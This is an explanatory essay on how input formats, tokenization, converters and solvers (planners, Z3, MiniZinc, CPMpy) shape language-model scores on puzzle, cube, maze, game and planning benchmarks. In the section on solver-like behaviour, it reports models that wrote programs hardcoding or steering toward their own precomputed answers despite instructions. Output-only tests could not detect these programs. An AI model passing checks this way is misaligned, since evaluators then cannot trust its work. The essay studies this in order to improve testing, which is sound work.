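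An error message helps only if the agent may try again. *Cube Bench*, the multiple-choice test, allows one answer in a fixed form and marks anything else wrong. On text questions about the best next move, Qwen3-Thinking 30B gave an answer in a valid form 77% of the time and a correct one 32% of the time. The other 23% count as wrong moves, whichever move the model had chosen. In CubeBench, GPT-5 could still pass after a rejected string and several failed searches.

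Documentation can remove a difficulty before the first attempt. The introductory page of *RubikTwophase* gives the string for a solved cube, which starts with nine U's, then nine R's, and so on. This shows the order of the faces and the letters to use, but not which way up each face goes, because a face of a solved cube looks the same however it is turned. The drawing in the documentation by muodov shows the orientation by numbering all 54 stickers. A scrambled cube printed next to its string would also give an agent a test case for its conversion.

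A test could also give the agent a legality check, a tool that reports whether a string describes a possible cube. GPT-5 built a partial one for itself, but it checked only the edges, so it could have passed a string with impossible corners. Even a string that lists all the correct pieces can describe an unsolvable cube, as Lin's count shows. The orientations of seven corners determine that of the eighth, the orientations of 11 edges determine that of the twelfth, and only half of the remaining arrangements are reachable. A cube taken apart and reassembled at random therefore has a one in 12 chance of being solvable.

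A full legality check lets an agent that can write code turn much of the conversion into a search, as GPT-5 did. This makes the conversion easier for agents that program well but does little for agents that have to write the string by hand. Some wrong inputs still pass the check. To catch them, the agent needs the correct string for at least one scrambled cube, or it has to look at the real cube after making the moves.

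The conversion gap therefore depends on the tool's messages and instructions as well as on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro might have lost fewer cubes to conversion if the tool's description had included a worked example with a scrambled cube. Gao and colleagues could test this by changing only the description and rerunning the same 40 string tasks.

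## Choosing the format in which the agent sees the problem

Testers can also change how much converting an agent has to do by changing the format of the observation instead of the solver. If CubeBench showed the cube as a string in the solver's own format, the agent could pass the string on unchanged. The format matters even without a solver, because the agent still has to work out the state of the problem from what it sees. Most of the experiments in this section have no solver, so their scores depend on both how well a model reads a problem and how well it solves it. But they present the same problems in different formats, and this shows how much the format alone can change a score.

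### How a character grid can lose its columns

Before a language model receives text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Most tokenizers get their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts from very small units and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text. Common sequences of characters therefore become single tokens. This works well for prose, but it can break up a grid in awkward places.

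Bridges is a puzzle in which numbered islands lie in a grid of water. The player joins them with horizontal and vertical bridges until every island has as many bridges as its number and all the islands are connected. Three rows of a small puzzle might look like this, with dots for water:

```
3..1.
..4.3
.....
```

Each row has five cells, but a tokenizer with single tokens for `..` and `.....` would split the first two rows into four tokens each and the third into one. Finding the vertical bridges requires knowing which cells are in the same column. A person can see this in the grid, but the model receives a single sequence of tokens in which the distance from a cell to the one below it varies.

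If 0 stands for water and commas separate the cells, the first row becomes `3,0,0,1,0`. As long as every digit, comma and line break is its own token, the cell directly below another is always ten tokens later.

Some grids already split evenly into tokens. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company's tokenizer produces about one token per character for the grids in ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games. Testers can check how their own grids are tokenized before running a model, at least if the tokenizer is public.

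### The same puzzles in four formats

*TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing et al., 2026) tested how much the format matters on six families of puzzle, with 50 puzzles per family at each of three difficulty levels, 900 in all. Nine models had to solve the puzzles by reasoning in text, without a solver or any way to run code. The prompt gave the rules and one worked example. A program checked each answer against the rules and gave no partial credit.

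The default format was a grid of plain characters. The researchers also showed the same puzzles as comma-separated integers, as integers in JSON (a standard notation for structured data, here a list of rows), and, for models that accept pictures, as plain characters with an image.

This table covers the three strongest models. Each cell gives the number of puzzles solved out of 150, first with plain characters and then with comma-separated integers.

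| Puzzle | Task | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 Mini | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | Join islands with the right number of bridges | 87 → 143 | 103 → 121 | 111 → 137 |
| Flow Free | Join matching dots with paths that fill the grid | 64 → 76 | 45 → 57 | 43 → 51 |
| Galaxies | Divide the grid into rotationally symmetric regions | 8 → 56 | 29 → 52 | 2 → 44 |
| Loopy | Draw one closed loop that fits the number clues | 9 → 20 | 16 → 34 | 13 → 24 |
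| Pattern | Fill cells to match the clues for each row and column | 99 → 104 | 113 → 80 | 79 → 66 |
| Undead | Place monsters so that the right number are visible, directly or in mirrors | 44 → 35 | 110 → 97 | 66 → 27 |

The integer format raised Gemini 3 Flash's score on Bridges by 37.3 percentage points and lowered DeepSeek V3.2's score on Undead by 26 points. It also moved Gemini 3 Flash from the weakest of the three models on Bridges, where it ranked with plain characters, to the strongest. A tester who used only one of these formats would have no reason to suspect that the ranking depended on the format.

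Uneven tokens can explain the gains but not the losses, since integers should line up the columns of an Undead grid too. Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on each model's tokenizer and training data, which is plausible, although they didn't vary either one separately. The symbols may also matter. The slashes that represent mirrors in Undead show which way each mirror leans. Replacing them with integers removes that cue, and the model might confuse the integers with the number clues around the edge.

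Difficulty can also reverse the effect of format. On easy Undead puzzles, GPT-5 Mini scored 49 out of 50 with integers and 44 with plain characters, but on hard ones it scored 12 with integers and 26 with plain characters. On hard Pattern puzzles, it scored 0 with integers and 22 with plain characters. A tester who compared the formats with this model on easy Undead puzzles would have chosen the worse format for hard ones.

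Even punctuation can affect how many puzzles a model solves. Gemini 3 Flash solved 30 of 50 easy Undead puzzles with comma-separated integers but only 6 with the JSON version. Adding the image could also help or hurt, even though the text stayed the same. GPT-5 Mini solved 27 fewer Pattern puzzles with the image, while Gemini 3 Flash solved 10 more.

So none of these formats is neutral, including the plain grid that a tester might use by default. A better format is also not always enough, since no model solved any hard Galaxies or Loopy puzzle in any of the formats.

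### Tools that report the state of the board

Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is extracting constraints from a spatial layout, not reasoning over them. A constraint is a condition the solution must meet, such as a certain island needing two more bridges. Part of their evidence comes from testing DeepSeek V3.2 with tools on 50 hard Bridges puzzles.

The model still saw the puzzle as plain characters, but it could now place bridges on a board kept by a separate program, which refused illegal moves. A second tool drew the current board in characters. Three others returned structured reports in JSON:

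- how many bridges each island has and how many it still needs
- which moves are legal
- which islands are connected, and which groups risk being cut off

No tool suggested a move or searched for a solution.

| Tools available | Solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 20 (40%) |
| Moves and drawn board | 13 (26%) |
| Moves and bridge counts | 23 (46%) |
| Moves, bridge counts and drawn board | 21 (42%) |
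| All except the drawn board | 25 (50%) |
| All | 25 (50%) |

The researchers take this as evidence that structured reports help and that the drawn board is at best redundant, but the differences are small. The full set of tools raised the number of puzzles solved by five, on one model and one puzzle family. Adding the drawn board to the moves and bridge counts lowered the number by two, and adding it to the full set did not lower it. The drop from 20 to 13 is larger, but in that comparison the model also had to make many separate tool calls, which the researchers blame for some of the loss.

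A bigger problem is that the tools do more than convert. To report that an island still needs two bridges, a program has to count the bridges and subtract. To list a legal move, it has to check the remaining capacity of the two islands being joined and whether another bridge is in the way. Maniparambil and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the reports include derived quantities that the grid doesn't show. Most people who solve these puzzles would call some of that work reasoning, so the tools also do a small part of the solving.

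The tools also keep track of the board. Without them, only half of the model's answers were valid boards, while with the structured reports nearly all were. GPT-5 Mini labelled the errors in DeepSeek V3.2's failed Bridges attempts, which were made without tools. The most common error, found in 47% of failures, was that the board the model described no longer matched its own moves. A tool that stores the board removes this error whether or not the model can read a grid.

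The format experiment is better evidence for the first half of the conclusion. On hard Bridges puzzles, DeepSeek V3.2 solved 37 of 50 with integers and no tools, 12 more than it solved with plain characters and the full set of tools. Integers don't compute anything for the model, so the gain of 17 puzzles over plain characters has to come from how the model reads the board.

The second half, that reasoning isn't the bottleneck, is harder to accept. In another experiment, the researchers gave DeepSeek V3.2 Bridges puzzles with a few wrong moves already made and asked it to continue. Its accuracy fell from 66.2% to 45.4% because it often kept building on the mistake. A model that can't recover from a bad start has a reasoning problem, even if it reads the grid perfectly. The conclusion also shouldn't be extended beyond Bridges, since no model could solve hard Galaxies or Loopy puzzles in any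 format.

A cleaner version of the tool experiment would return the same board as integers instead of a drawing, without counting or checking anything. If the model then did as well as with the structured reports, the benefit would come from the format. If it did worse, the computed quantities would account for some of the benefit.

### Mazes as lists, grids and pictures

A maze can be written as a grid of walls and open cells, or as a list of which cells connect, with entries such as `(0,0) <--> (0,1)`. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave four models both versions and asked for a path from start to goal. Their website, *SpatialBench*, labels the list "tokenized" and the grid "visual", but both are text that the model receives as tokens.

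The table shows how many of the 50 smallest mazes (five cells by five) each model solved when prompted to reason step by step before answering.

| Model | List of connections | Character grid |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43 (86%) | 17 (34%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39 (78%) | 13 (26%) |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 37 (74%) | 15 (30%) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 15 (30%) | 16 (32%) |

Uneven tokenization is probably not the main cause here, because the grid puts each cell in its own quotation marks, separated by commas. The list helps in a different way by showing which cells connect, while a model that sees the grid has to work this out from the positions of the walls. A path-finding program would need much the same list as input, so the tester has in effect already done the conversion.

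The list's advantage depends on the prompt. Without the instruction to reason first, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved only 4 of the 50 mazes from the list but 17 from the grid. Someone who tested the formats with only the shorter prompt would have concluded that the grid was better.

GPT-5 Mini's scores also raise doubts about the marking. In a separate task with the list format, the model judged which of two cells was closer to a third, by distance through the maze, and got all 200 questions right on mazes of the same size. A model that can do this should be able to find a path in more than 15 mazes out of 50. Li and colleagues counted a path as correct only if it matched the stored solution exactly, but their mazes contain loops and can have several valid routes, so some of GPT-5 Mini's "wrong" paths may have been valid. Checking every path against the walls would settle this and might also change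 the size of the gap between the formats.

A character grid looks much better when the alternative is a picture. *From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) gave models images of mazes, then repeated the test with a correct text grid in place of the image. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 6% to 80%, and Claude Opus 4.7's from 31% to 90%. Supplying a correct grid goes further than CubeBench's converter, which left the agent to read the picture itself.

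GPT-5.5 solved 96% of the mazes from images, 65 points more than Opus 4.7. When given the correct grid, Opus 4.7 solved 90%, so GPT-5.5 could have led by at most 10 points in that format. Most of the gap on images therefore comes from how well the models read the maze, not how well they find a path through it.

Rodríguez Salgado also found that the models typically copy the image into a text grid and then search through the possible paths step by step, even when instructed not to. A test meant to measure visual planning therefore measured how well the models transcribe a picture and search the result, and the tester had no simple way to prevent this.

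### Games that turn the screen into text

Tests based on video games often do this transcription for the model. The harness, the program that connects the model to the game, can pass on the screen as it is, a text description, or both. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) includes a perception module that testers can switch on or off. For grid-based games, the module reads object positions from the game's own data and lists them in a table, with entries such as "Box at (2,3)".

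The effect is clearest in Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. These are average scores over three runs, without the memory module that the harness also offers:

| Model | Screen only | With the text table |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| o4-mini | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0 | 0.0 |

All six models look about equally bad when given only the screen. With the table, which shows them where everything is, two stand out because they can plan several pushes ahead. The three that stayed at zero may have had trouble with both reading and planning.

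The table made less difference to the stronger models in 2048, a game of sliding numbered tiles. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell slightly, from 120.5 to 117.4, while random play scored 100.4. The board is small and its tiles have large printed numbers, so the models may have made few reading errors for the table to correct.

For Super Mario Bros. and the courtroom game Ace Attorney, *lmgame-Bench* has another language model, o3, describe the screen instead of taking text from the game's data. The player's score then depends partly on what o3's description includes. For grid games, the harness in *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) can supply exact text from the game's data, a model's description of a screenshot marked with grid lines and coordinates, or the marked screenshot together with the exact text. The grid lines make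 the screenshot easier to read, but only the exact text removes the need to read it.

Using such a module is reasonable in a test of planning. Without help from the harness, 40% of the runs in *lmgame-Bench* by models that accept images did no better than random play, which makes it hard to tell which model is better. But *lmgame-Bench* also lists visual perception first among the skills that Sokoban requires. With the text table switched on, the game no longer tests that skill and text-only models can play too, so the two settings need separate rankings.

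Public runs of Pokémon games are harder to compare, because each developer builds a different harness. The forum post *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* puts Gemini's run at about 68,000 actions and Claude's at about 215,000, with Gemini getting further in the game. Both models received screenshots with extra information drawn on them, along with key facts from the game's memory. But the harnesses differed in other ways, so the action counts don't measure the difference between the models alone.

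Extra text may not help much if the model can't connect it to what it sees. In *Research Notes*, an account of running three models on Pokémon Red, the experimenter noticed that Claude used a navigation tool badly because it didn't know which tile was which. The experimenter then let the models label places on the map and showed the labels in both the text and the screenshot. Claude stopped forgetting that it had already seen a particular building, but the benefit was marginal.

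Newer models need less of this help. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed with a harness that supplied only images. However, the blog post *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased* compares nine open-source Pokémon harnesses and finds that some labeled "vision-only" still read the player's coordinates and the current map from the game's memory. A model that receives its coordinates as text doesn't have to work out its position from the picture, so one has to check the input the harness sent to know which task the model faced.

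## Solvers that need a written model of the problem

A Rubik's Cube solver has the rules of the cube built in, so the agent only has to supply the positions of the stickers. To use a general-purpose solver, the agent must first write a model of the problem, including its rules. That model can contain errors that no check of its notation will catch.

### Planners, constraint solvers and optimisers

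A planner searches for a sequence of actions from a starting state to a goal. Most planners read the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. A PDDL problem consists of two files (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024, *Planetarium*). The domain file describes the possible actions and the conditions and effects of each. The problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. In Blocks World, a standard example in which a robot hand stacks blocks, the domain file specifies that the hand can pick up a block only if nothing lies on top of it, and the problem file records that block b1 is on the table.

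A constraint solver searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions. Z3 is a constraint solver that people often use through Python, and MiniZinc is a language for writing constraint problems that many solvers can process. An optimiser looks for the values that minimise or maximise a quantity, such as a cost. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), whose system *PEARL* trains a language model to work with optimisers, note that a missing constraint or a wrong index can lead to "silent but severe errors".

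### Three people and three chairs

*Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) uses a problem small enough to solve at a glance. Ann, Bob and Cy sit in chairs 1 to 3. Ann sits to the left of Bob, and Cy doesn't sit in chair 1.

Here is one way to write it for Z3 and for MiniZinc, without the lines that load libraries and start the search. The letters a, b and c stand for Ann's, Bob's and Cy's chairs.

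| In English | Z3 (in Python) | MiniZinc |
|---|---|---|
| Each person has a chair from 1 to 3 | `a, b, c = Ints("a b c")`, then `a >= 1, a <= 3` and the same for b and c | `var 1..3: a;` and the same for b and c |
| (not stated) | `Distinct(a, b, c)` | `alldifferent([a, b, c])` |
| Ann is to the left of Bob | `a < b` | `a < b` |
| Cy is not in chair 1 | `c != 1` | `c != 1` |

Rewriting the Z3 version as the MiniZinc version is conversion, which a short program could do without any information about people or chairs. Writing either version from the English is modelling, as the second row shows. The English never mentions that two people can't share a chair, because every reader takes this for granted, but the solver needs it written out. Without that line, six seatings satisfy the remaining conditions, and four of them put two people in the same chair. The solver would return one of the six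 and report success.

The third row also depends on understanding the wording. If "to the left of" means anywhere to the left, there are two solutions: Ann, Bob, Cy and Ann, Cy, Bob. If it means directly to the left, only the first is a solution. An agent that writes `a > b` by mistake gets a seating with Bob to the left of Ann, again without an error message.

A written model is much harder to mark than a cube string because it has many correct versions. A tester can compute the one correct cube string and compare it with the agent's letter by letter. If the agent's model uses one variable per chair and the tester's uses one per person, both can be correct without matching line by line.

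### SokoBench: a planner for a one-way corridor

The agent doesn't always have to write the whole model of the problem. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) supplied the PDDL domain file, so the language model had to write only the problem file.

One Sokoban test reduces the box-pushing game to a straight corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other, and a single box between them. The player can win only by walking in the same direction until the box reaches the goal. The corridors range in length from 5 to 100 in steps of 5, and each length comes in four orientations, making 80 maps. An answer counts only if it matches the shortest solution move for move.

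DeepSeek R1, GPT-5 Mini and gpt-oss-120b were also tested without a planner. Each model received the rules, the map as text characters and one solved example, and tried every map eight times. Accuracy was good on short corridors but collapsed on long ones, with serious trouble beyond about 25 to 30 moves. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy had an odd peak around length 50, which the researchers suspect comes from memorised training data.

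With the planner, the model received four kinds of help:

- a domain file with the rules of Sokoban, written and checked by people
- a tool that checked whether the problem file was well formed
- a planner that solved the problem and reported any errors
- up to three attempts

Only GPT-5 Mini could use these tools reliably. DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku had trouble calling the tools, writing coherent problem files or stopping. With the tools, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy fell more slowly and evenly as the corridors got longer, but Monti and colleagues describe the overall improvement as modest.

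This happened because the planner, which can handle a corridor of any length, often received the wrong corridor. In 320 runs (four for each map), only seven errors came from faulty syntax. In most of the other failures, GPT-5 Mini had written a legal problem file for a different map. The player walked in the right direction but stopped too early, so the model had probably miscounted the squares. A corridor that is three squares too short is still a valid Sokoban map, so the planner solves it without reporting an error.

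GPT-5 Mini also did much worse on vertical corridors than on horizontal ones. The two are equally easy for the planner, so the difference must come from how the model reads the map. A vertical corridor has a line break after every square, and Monti and colleagues suggest that so many line breaks make the map hard for the model to parse. Other models had similar trouble with character grids in TopoBench.

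The researchers conclude that a solver cannot fully make up for a language model that represents space badly, and they suspect a limitation in the architecture of these models. Their data support the first claim for GPT-5 Mini, but testing one small model with one text format is not enough to support the second. None of the tools they describe let the model run its own code, and one line of Python could have counted the squares. They propose trying grids with numbered rows and columns in future work.

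SokoBench's planner setting mostly tests format conversion, because the rules were already written. Its score is weak evidence of how well a model can plan and no evidence of how well it can write a game's rules.

### When one step is too many

In *Representation Alignment as a Bottleneck in LLM-Based Retrosynthesis Planning*, Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to write both PDDL files. Retrosynthesis means working backwards from a molecule to a series of reactions that produces it. The models received each molecule in SMILES, which represents a chemical structure as a line of text, and had to produce a planning problem in which every reaction is an action.

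When all seven models had to convert SMILES to PDDL in one step, the planner found no valid route from anything they wrote. Yoo and colleagues then split the work into stages. The models matched short names with molecules, listed each reaction's inputs and outputs, and then wrote the PDDL. With correct input at each stage, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 produced solvable problems every time. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 did equally well when each stage used the model's own output from the previous stage, and 98.6% of their routes matched the reference.

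The same two models therefore went from 0% to 100% without being given any correct answers. A tester who had tried only the one-step version could easily have concluded that the models can't plan chemical syntheses. Yoo and colleagues attribute the failure to the jump between representations, not to a lack of reasoning ability. That fits the results, but the researchers also did some of the modelling when they designed the stages. They chose to replace each molecule with a name and to describe a reaction only by its inputs and outputs, which is a large part of turning chemistry into a planning problem. The experiment doesn't show whether the models would have found this simplification themselves.

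### Parsing, solving and stating the right problem

A written model can pass at three levels. It parses if the solver can read it, yields a solution if the solver also finds an answer, and states the right problem if that answer also answers the original question. The chairs model with `a > b` passes the first two levels and fails the third.

In 2024, Zuo and colleagues had GPT-4o write problem files from English descriptions of planning problems. Of these files, 96.1% parsed, 94.4% were solvable and only 24.8% were correct. To test correctness, they turned each file into a graph of objects and facts and compared it with the graph of a reference file, so the names of objects and the order of facts didn't matter. Their program also filled in goal facts that follow from the stated ones, so a short goal and a long one could count as the same.

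These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and even when they were published they didn't measure misunderstanding alone. A PDDL file can give each object a type, such as "ball" or "room", but two of the three domains in Planetarium don't use types. The models kept adding them anyway, probably because many published versions of these domains have them. When Zuo and colleagues ignored the types, accuracy rose sharply. Much of the gap between solvable and correct was therefore due to the added types.

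The descriptions in Planetarium also vary in how much modelling they require. Some list every fact, such as that b2 is on b3 and b3 is on the table, and the model can translate them almost sentence by sentence. Others give only the heights of the towers and ask the robot to turn each tower upside down, so the model has to work out where each block ends up. These abstract descriptions were harder, as one would expect if modelling is more difficult than conversion.

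In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 Mini the domain file and up to three attempts at each problem file, with feedback after each failure. They accepted a file if it parsed, used the domain's vocabulary correctly and led to a valid plan, and if a second call to the language model found no conflict with the English description. On 60 problems from Planetarium, with one worked example in the prompt, they accepted 35 files (58.3%). Only 25 of the 60 (41.7%) were equivalent to the reference, and 12 of the accepted files were not.

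The gap was far wider on 60 problems in PDDL 2.1, a version of the language that adds numbers and durations. Rosa and colleagues accepted 44 files (73.3%), but only four (6.7%) matched the reference. They report the same general pattern for two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

The 6.7% probably understates the models' performance. A file matches only if it has the same objects, starting facts, goal and quantity to optimise as the reference, but a file that differs can still be a faithful model of the text. The researchers read 24 files from across their experiments and judged 17 of them faithful. The language model that served as a critic agreed with them on only 13 of the 24, rejecting eight faithful files and accepting three unfaithful ones. That is little better than chance, so a check by a language model is a poor substitute for a reference.

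### What solver feedback can repair

An agent that gets an error message can correct its model and try again. According to *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), planners reliably expose mistakes, such as undeclared objects, that make a problem invalid or unsolvable. But a planner has no access to the English description, so it can't detect when a solvable problem doesn't match that description.

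*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) defines the solvability–faithfulness gap as the difference between the share of outputs that are solvable and the share that are faithful. For GPT-4o in Planetarium, this gap would be 69.6 percentage points. In that paper's experiments, a Qwen model that revised its work using solver messages produced more solvable problems, but the share that were faithful stayed much lower than the share that were solvable. The revisions often fixed local syntax or type errors without getting the effects of actions right.

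Feedback can make a correct written model worse. In one set of 60 planning problems about depots, deliveries and satellites, Rosa and colleagues found that 40 first attempts matched the reference. After revision, only 34 did, although the number of accepted files rose from 24 to 25. The critic probably caused part of this decline, because it prompted the language model to correct files that had no errors.

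Checking only an optimiser's final number can also miss errors in the written model. Suppose Cy wants the lowest possible chair number. The correct answer is 2, with Ann in chair 1 and Bob in chair 3. A written model that omits the rule against sharing chairs also gives 2, even if it puts Bob in the same chair as Cy. Lu and colleagues reward their system when the optimiser's value agrees with a reference value, which they acknowledge is a practical proxy that doesn't certify the written model as correct. By this measure, a language model with 4 billion parameters that they trained to test and revise its work outscored DeepSeek V3.2, which has 685 billion but had to answer from a prompt alone. Practice with the solver can evidently outweigh a large difference in size, at least when the standard is agreement on the final value.

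### CP-Agent: every problem solved, on a repaired benchmark

The best result for repeated feedback comes from *CP-Agent* (Szeider, 2025). Its agent solved all 101 constraint problems in CP-Bench in each of three runs. The problems are written in English and include timetables, puzzles and packing tasks.

The agent used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and wrote its models with CPMpy, a Python library that can pass the same model to different solvers. It worked in a Python session that kept its variables between steps, so it could build a model piece by piece, run it and read the result. Its instructions on constraint modelling were fewer than 50 lines long, and the agent did no better with an earlier version of about 800 lines.

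In one log, the agent had to replace letters with digits so that a sum of 20-digit numbers came out right. It first treated each number as a single large integer, and the solver failed because it couldn't represent values of that size. The agent then rewrote the model to add column by column with carries, as one does on paper, and found the answer. It had understood the puzzle correctly from the start, and the feedback helped by revealing a limit of the solver.

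Before the test, Szeider also changed the benchmark in three ways:

- He clarified 31 ambiguous problem statements.
- He added an exact output format to all 101 problems.
- He corrected 19 of the reference models used for marking, ten of which rejected valid solutions and nine of which had errors of logic.

The earlier best result on CP-Bench was about 70%, roughly 30 points below the agent's. Szeider writes that the two results can't be compared directly. The earlier test used GPT-4 Turbo, followed a fixed procedure without solver feedback, and ran on the original benchmark. All three changed in the agent's test, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the agent.

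The corrections to the reference models could account for much of the difference. If each of the 19 faulty references had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect agent would have scored only 81% on the original benchmark. The real loss was probably smaller, since a correct answer can sometimes satisfy a faulty reference.

The output formats specify details such as whether to count from 0 or from 1. An agent that gets these details wrong has mistranslated its answer, but it may still have modelled the problem correctly.

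The clarified statements are a more mixed case. One used the term "magic square" for a magic sequence, which is a different puzzle, so a more skilled agent would have done no better. Another asked for a shortest round trip but didn't specify whether to round distances or cut off the decimals. In a crossword problem, however, Szeider added the length of each slot and the places where words cross, which the original had shown only in a drawing of the grid. These additions give the agent constraints that it would otherwise have had to read from the drawing, although Szeider writes that the changes don't make the problems easier and considers this one unsolvable without the additions.

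The clarifications and the feedback did not enable every model to solve every problem. Szeider gave six models the same agent and the same clarified statements for ten of the problems, with three runs each. Sonnet 4.5 solved everything, while DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded in 83% of its runs and Grok in 80%. Neither DeepSeek nor Grok ever solved a basketball timetable with nine kinds of constraint. Sonnet 4.5 did not always need the feedback. It ran code only once in every run on about 20 of the 101 problems. Running Sonnet 4.5 without feedback on the clarified benchmark, and with feedback on the original one, would show how much each change contributed.

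The choice of solver language can affect the score. Szeider reports that in the original CP-Bench tests, models that answered directly reached up to 65% with Python libraries but only about 50% with MiniZinc. The problems were the same, so the difference must come largely from how well the models can write each notation.

Szeider checked the agents' solutions, not their models, and accepted any solution that satisfied every condition in the reference and, where relevant, was optimal. This is a sound way to check answers, but a faulty model can pass by luck. For example, the chairs model without the rule against sharing has six solutions, two of which are correct.

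### Models that do the solver's work themselves

A correct answer also doesn't show whether the language model or the solver found it. Amonkar and colleagues examined what language models write before they produce a program for a solver. They use the term "solver-like behaviour" for cases where a model tries out, assigns or rules out values itself. In the chairs problem, deciding that each person needs a variable is modelling, whereas it is solving to reason that Ann must be in chair 1 because Bob has to sit to her right and Cy can't have that chair.

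DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.8-27B were tested on scheduling meetings, planning visits across a city, logic puzzles and Blocks World. The models wrote programs in Z3 or PDDL, where a solver does the search, or in plain Python, where the program must do its own search. Each model wrote a single program and had no chance to run and correct it. The Z3 and Python prompts told the models to let the program solve the problem instead of solving it themselves in prose.

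The researchers collected 2,000 generations, each containing the model's reasoning and the program it wrote. Another language model labelled every paragraph of reasoning, and its labels matched a human's on 103 of 110 sample paragraphs. Solver-like behaviour appeared in 85% of the reasoning traces and took up 24% of all reasoning tokens. In 77% of the traces, the model worked out a complete answer before it wrote the program.

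Most of this work was wasted, because the program usually recomputed the answer. But 163 of the 1,791 programs that ran (9%) reused at least part of the model's own answer. The table shows how this happened, using the chairs problem as an example.

| Program | What it would do in the chairs problem | Number | Correct when the model's own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded | Print "Ann 1, Bob 2, Cy 3" | 47 | 0 of 19 |
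| Partly fixed | Put Cy in chair 3 and search for the rest | 88 | 1 of 13 |
| Steered | Search in an order that makes the expected seating come first | 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Independent | Search under all the conditions | 1,628 | 27 of 84 |

All 26 hardcoded programs whose model had reached the right answer passed, so a test that checks only the output can't distinguish them from programs that really search. However, 40 of the 47 cases of hardcoding came from gpt-oss-120b planning visits in Python, where no solver was available. Even among independent programs, 37 of the 84 whose model had reached a wrong answer printed that same answer. Most likely, the model had misread the problem and put the same misreading into its program.

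How much of the problem a model solved itself had no detectable effect on whether its program was correct. Models did more of the solving themselves in Python than in Z3 or PDDL. Part of the difference between Python and PDDL in Blocks World may come from the PDDL prompt, which included a reference problem file that the Python prompt lacked.

A model given a solver may therefore still solve the problem itself. How much this matters depends on how hard the problems are. On CubeBench's long tasks, no model solved any cube without the solver, so the successes with it must be due to the solver. On problems that a model can solve without a solver, a high score could reflect good modelling, good solving or both. Szeider published the programs that CP-Agent wrote, so readers could check them for copied answers.

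### Hiding the values

Amonkar and colleagues explicitly instructed the models, with examples, not to solve the problem in their reasoning, but this reduced the share of solver-like text by only about a quarter. Putting five problems in one prompt shortened all of the reasoning and lowered accuracy by about six points.

A third method worked far better. The researchers replaced the specific values in each problem with placeholders, such as `Person1` for a name and `T3` for a time, and numbered the times in random order. The program received the real values only when it ran. In the chairs problem, the last condition might become "Cy does not sit in chair N1". The model can still write `c != N1`, but it can't work out the seating, because that depends on whether N1 is 1, 2 or 3.

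With placeholders, tokens spent on solver-like behaviour fell by 97%, from 2,820 to 78 per problem. Measured accuracy was 2.6 points higher, though the margin of error includes zero. The largest accuracy gain, from 66% to 82%, was for gpt-oss-120b planning visits in Python. This setting had most of the hardcoded programs, which placeholders make impossible.

With placeholders, Qwen's reasoning became 54% longer, apparently because more of it went into making its programs handle values it wasn't given. The researchers tried placeholders with only two of the models and two of the four kinds of problem, the ones where the values are easy to separate from the structure. They are harder to separate in a puzzle such as Sokoban, where the layout of the walls is itself the problem.

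Where placeholders are possible, a tester could also run the same program with several sets of values. A chairs program without the rule against sharing might return a valid seating by chance for one value of N1, but it would be less likely to do so for all of them.

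## Deciding whether to supply a converter

A converter can raise an agent's score without making the agent better at the rest of the task. Whether testers should supply one therefore depends on what they will use the score for.

### Three purposes

| Purpose | What the testers want to know | Supply a converter? |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing one faculty | Whether a model has a particular ability, such as planning | Yes, unless conversion is part of that ability |
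| Predicting performance in use | How often the agent will succeed once people deploy it | Only if the deployed system will have one |
| Finding the most a model can do | Whether a model could do something dangerous with help that is easy to add | Yes, along with other cheap help |

Claude Sonnet 4 solved 7 of CubeBench's 20 short string tasks without the converter and all 20 with it. A company planning to deploy the model without a converter should have expected a score closer to 7. A safety assessor would have used the score of 20, and a researcher studying conversion would have needed both scores.

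Testers who want to measure one ability try to make everything else in the task easy, but what should be made easy can differ between two tests of the same game. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes games of blindfold chess in which each model receives the opening as a list of moves and after that only the opponent's latest move. The model never sees a board, a FEN string or a list of legal moves. A FEN string would be harmless in most chess tests, but here it would remove the need to remember the position, which is the ability the test is supposed to measure.

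Jian, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Patterns*, used CubeBench's cubes to measure how well models read a picture. They dropped the stage in which the agent turns the faces and scored the 54-letter string. They also printed a number on every sticker and asked for the colours in that order, so the model didn't have to work out how the string arranges the faces. They counted a run as a failure if the model analysed the image with code. GPT-5 had used such a program to read the images in CubeBench, so its original scores on pictures depended partly on how well it could program.

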